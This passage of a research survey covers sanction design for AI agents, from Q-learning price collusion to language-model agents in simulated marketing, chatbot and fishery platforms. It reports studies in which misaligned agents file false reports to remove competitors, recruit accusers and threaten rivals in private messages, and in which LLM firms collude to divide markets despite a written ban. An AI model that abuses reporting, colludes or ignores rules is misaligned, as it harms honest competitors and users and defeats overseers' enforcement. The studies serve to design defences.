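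The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for one period. The other agent cut its own price in response, and both gradually returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. The size of the response hardly depended on the size of the violation. Among pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78, the other agent cut its price by about 13% whether the first had cut to 1.74 or to 1.43. In this report's terms, the response was a flat, moderate and temporary sanction. It made more than 95% of the first agent's price cuts unprofitable.

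Calvano and colleagues never saw agents adopt a "grim trigger", a strategy of responding to a single price cut with permanently low prices. They explain that agents trying random prices would eventually trigger this punishment by accident and then be stuck with low prices. Permanent exclusion at the first flag has the same weakness, because an agent could trigger it by accident while exploring.

Later studies found other patterns:

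- In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), the Q-learning program settled on a punishment that lasted a single period.
- *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which such programs would learn a grim trigger after all, or return to competitive prices after a deviation and then raise them step by step.
- Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, studied agents that could not tell whether low prices came from a rival or from weak demand. Their price wars began harshly and then faded, and weak demand set them off too, so they also fell on rivals that had not deviated.
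- *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) looked at cases where a price cut did pay. About 20% of them still showed a punishment, but it was too weak to deter the cut and did not grow stronger with more training.

None of these patterns is a graduated sanction. An agent that sees only the most recent prices could hardly learn one, because it has no record of earlier violations.

It is also doubtful that the responses are sanctions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the original result with 1,024 pairs of agents and then forced some agents to raise their prices instead. In 960 pairs the rival still responded with a price cut, although a cartel would have no reason to punish a higher price. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point or cycle. The return to high prices is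 therefore weak evidence of punishment, since these pairs would have returned after any disturbance.

The deterrence was incomplete too. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the original study. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each agent's fixed behaviour, it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The average gain was still 10.4% in five pairs that they trained until the agents' behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done. High prices lasted because the agents had never tried such a plan and stopped trying new actions once their random exploration had faded out. An agent can go on avoiding a harmless action after one heavy fine for the same reason.

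The learned behaviour also didn't transfer to new partners. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67. When the researchers matched agents from different pairs and switched off learning, the average fell to 0.13. A regulator could therefore break up such collusion without a fine by changing the partners, but agents that keep learning can rebuild it over tens of thousands of periods.

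## Penalties among language-model agents

A language-model agent can read about a penalty in its instructions and change its conduct before it has broken any rule, whereas the pricing agents could learn about a price war only by starting one. Rare, heavy penalties may therefore work better on a language-model agent than on a reinforcement learner. The later steps of a graduated schedule can also influence a language-model agent that has never reached them.

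Some evidence suggests that models respond to penalties they have only read about. In *Law in Silico* (2025), the model Qwen2.5-72B played citizens who could commit theft, assault or prostitution. The more severe the prompt made the legal consequences sound, the lower the simulated crime rates were. Roodman's review showed that people respond much less to severity. But the model was playing people, and it may only have been reproducing the common belief that harsh laws deter crime. When the prompt for one country left out punishment, the model assumed that the law was lenient on prostitution. A platform that doesn't state its penalties may likewise leave agents to guess them.

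It is less clear that models reason about penalties several steps ahead. Teo's small Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a public good when the game had no fixed end, as agents that plan ahead might, but they kept contributing in an announced last round, when free-riding could have no later consequences. Teo concludes that they associate certain kinds of game with cooperation and do not work backwards from the end. Teo also cites a benchmark of 25 models by Affonso (2026), in which models stopped cooperating in the last round. An agent that plans this well can take a distant penalty into account, but it will also recognize that exclusion has no effect after the last round.

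A sanction on a language model can also consist of words alone. *SCENE* (2026) put models into group chats whose scripted members followed a local norm. The more often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had seen the norm before they first broke it, the less often they broke it again. Four open-weight models did not show this pattern. Some breaches came from habit. The models followed a norm of informal address 99% of the time, but a norm of formal address much less often. A graduated schedule would punish each of these habitual breaches more heavily than the last, although the agent may only need a clearer instruction.

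### False reports against competitors

An agent that understands the rules can also work out how to turn them against its rivals. Ye and Steinhardt studied this in three simulated environments:

| Environment | What agents compete for | Examples of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Votes from 64 simulated users | No deceptive or discriminatory claims |
| Chatbot services | More votes than a rival that answers the same request | No harmful content or privacy violations |
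| Fishery | Fish from a shared lake | Sustainable catches and honest reporting |

The first two environments had 16 to 64 agents and the fishery had 4 to 20. Half of the agents in each were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of these by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to marketing or fishing, and others by prompting, with instructions that ranged from winning at all costs to using reports as a weapon. Every agent could read the norms and report others for breaking them. The only sanction for a violation was removal for the rest of the 15 rounds.

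At first, any report led to the accused agent's removal. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned agents filed many false reports, and compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as violators. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. Some wrote in their reasoning that a report could eliminate a competitor, and a few used private messages to recruit other accusers or threaten rivals.

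In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. A marketing agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not, while a fishing agent gains most from the removal of those that overfish, because they deplete the stock it depends on. But agents prompted to win at all costs accused others so indiscriminately that most of the fishery's agents were gone within three rounds.

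False reports increased when Ye and Steinhardt doubled the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 samples, but did not clearly increase with the number of competitors. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved much like the first.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. They all remove an agent for a violation, but they differ in how they treat the agent that reports it:

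| Mechanism | When it checks a report | What a false report costs the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | Nothing |
| Checked | Always | Nothing |
| Backfire | Always | Removal |
| RepVote | When the accusers' combined reputation reaches 0.67 | Reputation, with the same weight each time |
| EscRepVote | When the accusers' combined reputation reaches 0.67 | Reputation, with a weight that grows each time |

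The checks use a very small language model because a large one would be too expensive for a platform with many reports. Filing a false report is also a violation. Backfire punishes it with the maximum sanction, RepVote with a flat one, and EscRepVote with a graduated one.

An agent's reputation estimates how reliable its reports are:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *F*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check and *F* is the total weight of those that failed. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, or 0.67, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. In RepVote, each false report adds 1 to *F*. In EscRepVote, the first adds 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. For an agent with no accurate reports, this gives:

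| False reports so far | Reputation, RepVote | Reports needed for a check | Reputation, EscRepVote | Reports needed for a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

The columns on reports show how many accusers with each record are needed to have an agent checked. After three false reports, an agent in EscRepVote has almost no influence over who gets checked, but it can still post or fish, because the sanction removes only the power it misused.

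### Reputation laundering

An agent can repair its reputation by mixing accurate reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. A marketing agent might report two real violations, regain its credibility and spend it on a false accusation against a strong competitor. The number of accurate reports it needs to get back to 0.67 depends on the weight of the false ones:

| False reports | Weight always 1 | Weight always 3 | Weight 3, 6, 9, … |
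|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

With constant weights, an agent can keep offsetting false reports with accurate ones forever. If it files 300 reports in total, it can include 100 false ones at a weight of 1, or 42 at a weight of 3, and still have a final reputation of at least 0.67. If the weight grows with each false report, it can include only nine. Ye and Steinhardt prove that with growing weights, the reputation of any agent with a steady share of false reports eventually falls towards zero, because the total weight of its false reports grows with the square of their number, while the total weight of its accurate reports grows only in proportion to theirs.

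The proof also applies to honest agents that make mistakes. Suppose 5% of an honest agent's reports fail the check, either because it misjudged a post or because the small checking model did. Its reputation is still 0.68 after 100 reports, but falls to 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. With a constant weight of 3, its reputation would settle at about 0.86. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short for this to matter much, but a platform that runs for years would have to either let old false reports expire or use a constant weight of 3 and accept that a launderer can get away with up to one false report in seven.

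### Which mechanism separated violators from the rest

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt track the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each removes. A mechanism scores 1 if it does no better than random removal, and 3 if it steadily removes violators at three times the rate of compliant agents.

| Environment and misaligned agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
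|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hinted at abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
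| Chatbot, hinted at abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hinted at abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. In eight of them it also needed less checking than the mechanism that checks every report. Backfire was less consistent. It came first in five settings, with scores up to 6.83, but it also had the worst score in the table, 0.72, which means it removed compliant agents faster than violators.

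Backfire's maximal sanction did well where a failed report was strong evidence of bad intent. All five of its wins came in settings where the prompt had suggested or ordered abuse, so most of the agents it removed for false reports were misaligned. In other settings it also removed honest agents whose reports had failed by mistake. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, so it penalizes an honest mistake much less. A platform operator who doesn't know what kind of agents the platform will attract has good reason to prefer EscRepVote's graduated sanction.

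It is less certain how much of the advantage comes from escalation. EscRepVote increases the weight of repeated false reports, but it also gives the first one three times the weight that RepVote does. In a further test, Ye and Steinhardt started the weights at 1 instead of 3, so that escalation was the only difference. This version beat RepVote's main results in six of nine settings. However, scores for the same mechanism in the same setting differed by up to 0.8 between the main runs and this test, so the result is weak evidence. They did not test a constant weight of 3.

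The scores also count only removals. They can't show whether any agent filed fewer false reports because its earlier ones had reduced its credibility, so they are better evidence of containment than of deterrence.

Only the penalty for false reports was graduated. Any deceptive post or excessive catch led to removal, whatever its severity. Milder penalties could not have earned a better score, because an agent with a single violation counts as a violator, just like one that deceives users in every round. Ye and Steinhardt suggest rate limits and temporary suspensions as future work. They expect these to suit doubtful evidence better and make mistakes less harmful, but also to weaken the incentive to comply.

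### A graduated ladder for colluding firms

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper, argues that agent societies need institutions that make sanctions interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, but not necessarily more punishment. The paper proposes ways to test such institutions but reports no results of its own.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, did test an institution with several of these features. Two language-model firms repeatedly decide how much to produce of two goods, and each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. They can compete in both markets, or each can leave one market to the other and charge buyers more. A program looks for signs of such a division in the public sales figures and applies a ladder of sanctions:

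1. A public warning costs the firm nothing.
2. Fines then take 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the profit from the round, with a minimum of $200.
3. A suspension shuts the firm out of the market for a fixed period, for example five rounds.

A firm can also climb back down. Two rounds of renewed competition earn it a credit that lowers its fine by one level, and warnings and suspensions expire. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the ladder with a market without rules and with a written ban in the firms' prompts, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings:

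| 90 runs each | No rules | Written ban | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |

The ban alone barely reduced collusion, and two GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. The agents had read the ban but largely ignored it until it was enforced. The ladder of sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. Over the 90 runs, firms received 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

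This is good evidence that sanctions work on language models, but it doesn't show that the sanctions have to escalate, because no regime used a flat fine. A rough calculation suggests that a flat fine might have been enough. With the demand and cost figures from the study by Lin and colleagues (2024) that the experiment replicates, each firm earns about 1,444 per round if both compete and 1,800 if they divide the markets perfectly. The gain from collusion is 356, while the lowest fine, 35% of 1,800, is 630. That fine outweighs the gain if the program catches collusion in at least 57% of rounds. The highest fine would outweigh it at a detection rate of 20%, so the higher steps matter mainly if detection is poor.

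The ladder also included a notice each round telling firms their status, the penalties and how to recover. This information may account for some of the improvement. Separating the effects would require testing one regime with notices but no fines, and another with a flat fine. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (November 2026) calls for systematic comparisons of this kind.

The fines are proportional in one sense, since they rise with profit, but they take a share of the whole profit rather than only the gain from collusion. If the program wrongly fined a firm that was competing, the lowest fine would take about 505 of its 1,444 in profit, although the firm had gained nothing improperly.

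### Returning the catch

A sanction can also undo the violation. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, added one greedy outsider to a group of language-model agents that shared a fishery. Cooperation collapsed, and the fish were gone within two to three rounds. Social pressure usually didn't prevent this, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider by talking to it.

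The group's results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families when a majority vote could immediately return an agent's catch to the lake. Ejecting the outsider or returning the catch after a delay worked less well.

A simple example shows why the timing could matter so much. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each round doubles, up to a limit of 100. Five members take 8 tonnes each and the outsider takes 50, which leaves 10. Ejecting the outsider prevents future violations but doesn't repair the damage from the first one, so the stock grows back only to 20 tonnes, and the members use it up in the next round if they fish as before. If the group instead returns the 50 tonnes at once, 60 remain and the lake is full again by the next round. If it returns them only after the remaining fish have doubled, the next round starts with 70.

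Restitution is proportional because an agent loses as many tonnes as it took, so nobody has to rate the severity of the violation or design a scale. Restitution also needs no record of earlier violations, so it suits agents that can change their names. It protects the lake even if the outsider never responds to the penalty.

Returning the catch is a weaker deterrent because, like any confiscation without a fine, it needs a high rate of detection. Suppose the outsider can take 50 tonnes or comply with a limit of 8. If the group returns the whole catch with probability *p*, overfishing yields 50(1 − *p*) tonnes on average, which is more than 8 unless *p* is at least 84%.

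Returning the whole catch is also harsh near the limit, since an agent that takes 9 tonnes instead of 8 loses all 9. The group could return only the excess, but then an agent that overfished would never do worse than one that complied, and it would do better whenever the group failed to detect the excess. A small additional fine would solve this. Restitution also requires something that can be returned, which some violations don't leave. For example, a platform can't make users forget a deceptive post.

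### Which models choose to sanction

In the fishery, the members had to vote for each sanction. Whether language models use the power to sanction depends on the model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

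| | Contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 | Not given |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
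| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than most of the others, and o1-mini usually avoided the group where others could sanction it. Its stated reason was that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff when there was no enforcement. An agent that reasons this way will not join a platform with sanctions if it can do business elsewhere.

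All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the opposite. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but each punishment destroys four tokens. At high effort, o3-mini contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens per round, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10. It ended up with less than the 40 tokens it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The o3-mini figure comes from a single run, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

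The experiment can't show whether the models would graduate their penalties. The agents received new identifiers in every round, so none of them could recognise a repeat offender.

When models write their own rules, they seem to avoid peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed the rules for three environments in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties, but only ones that the system or an overseer would impose. They never suggested that an agent should give up some of its own resources to punish another, although an evolutionary search for good rules did arrive at peer punishment. Leaving penalties to the system or an overseer does avoid most of the danger of retaliation.

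*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies peer punishment among agents that share a common resource. The language-model agents decided whether to punish and whom, but not how severely. The penalty varied only in a version with programmed agents. Heavier penalties generally helped these groups survive longer when the resource grew back at a moderate rate, though not in strict proportion. When punishment stopped after 15 rounds, cooperation soon declined.

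Gupta and colleagues tested three of the language models without a shared norm. Groups that could neither vote on a norm nor learn from successful members survived for an average of 16 rounds, compared with 21 across all four versions of the test. Groups that could only learn from successful members survived for 18, and groups that could only vote survived for 27. Agreement on what counts as a violation therefore seems to matter. The effect of punishment on these models remains unknown, because every version of the test included punishment.

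### How severely models punish

A platform could also ask a language model to decide the size of a penalty. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) describes an early test of this with GPT-3 models. In each scenario, someone had broken an agreement or harmed another person, and the model chose a harsh, proportionate or lenient punishment. Among models trained to follow instructions, the larger ones were more likely to choose the proportionate option.

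The preference was not stable. When Chan and colleagues asked one of the largest models for advice in open conversation, it first recommended the lenient punishment in seven of nine cases. The right answers were also unclear, because people who checked machine-written scenarios often accepted a punishment as lenient when the researchers did not.

Most later experiments have offered only one punishment, of fixed size. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), for example, a model can choose whether to give up 6 points to take 30 away from a partner who gave nothing. A test with a fixed punishment can still show whether a model distinguishes between mild and serious violations, because the model can punish serious ones more often.

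*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested four models and about 1,000 people. One player divided 30 points between itself and another, and an observer could give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to reduce the divider's share to zero. People punished more often when the division was more unfair, and less often when punishing took more of their points. The average penalty they imposed was therefore roughly proportional to the unfairness, even though every punishment took the divider's whole share.

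The models came closer to a flat penalty than people did. They rarely punished an equal division, but their punishment rate jumped when the divider kept 16 points and gave 14, and then hardly changed up to a division of 20 to 10. A divider who took one point more than an equal share was therefore likely to lose all 16. The models were also less sensitive than people to their own costs, although the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.

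Liu and colleagues also found that models punished more when the prompt required them to rate their feelings about the division first. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steering models towards anger tended to make them recommend harsher punishments for negligence when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the effect shrank, disappeared or reversed in some models. An angrily worded complaint might therefore lead to a heavier penalty than a calm one about the same violation, although neither experiment tested complaints.

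Models may also intervene when people would hold back. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that models overestimate how readily observers act against someone who breaks a norm. People consider how serious the violation is, how close they are to the violator and whether someone else has a better claim to respond.

A platform that uses language models as judges could avoid much of this inconsistency by having them decide only the facts, such as how many tonnes an agent caught or which claim in a post was false, and using a published schedule to set the penalty. The models could still get the facts wrong, but inconsistency or bias in their judgments about severity would no longer affect the size of the fine.
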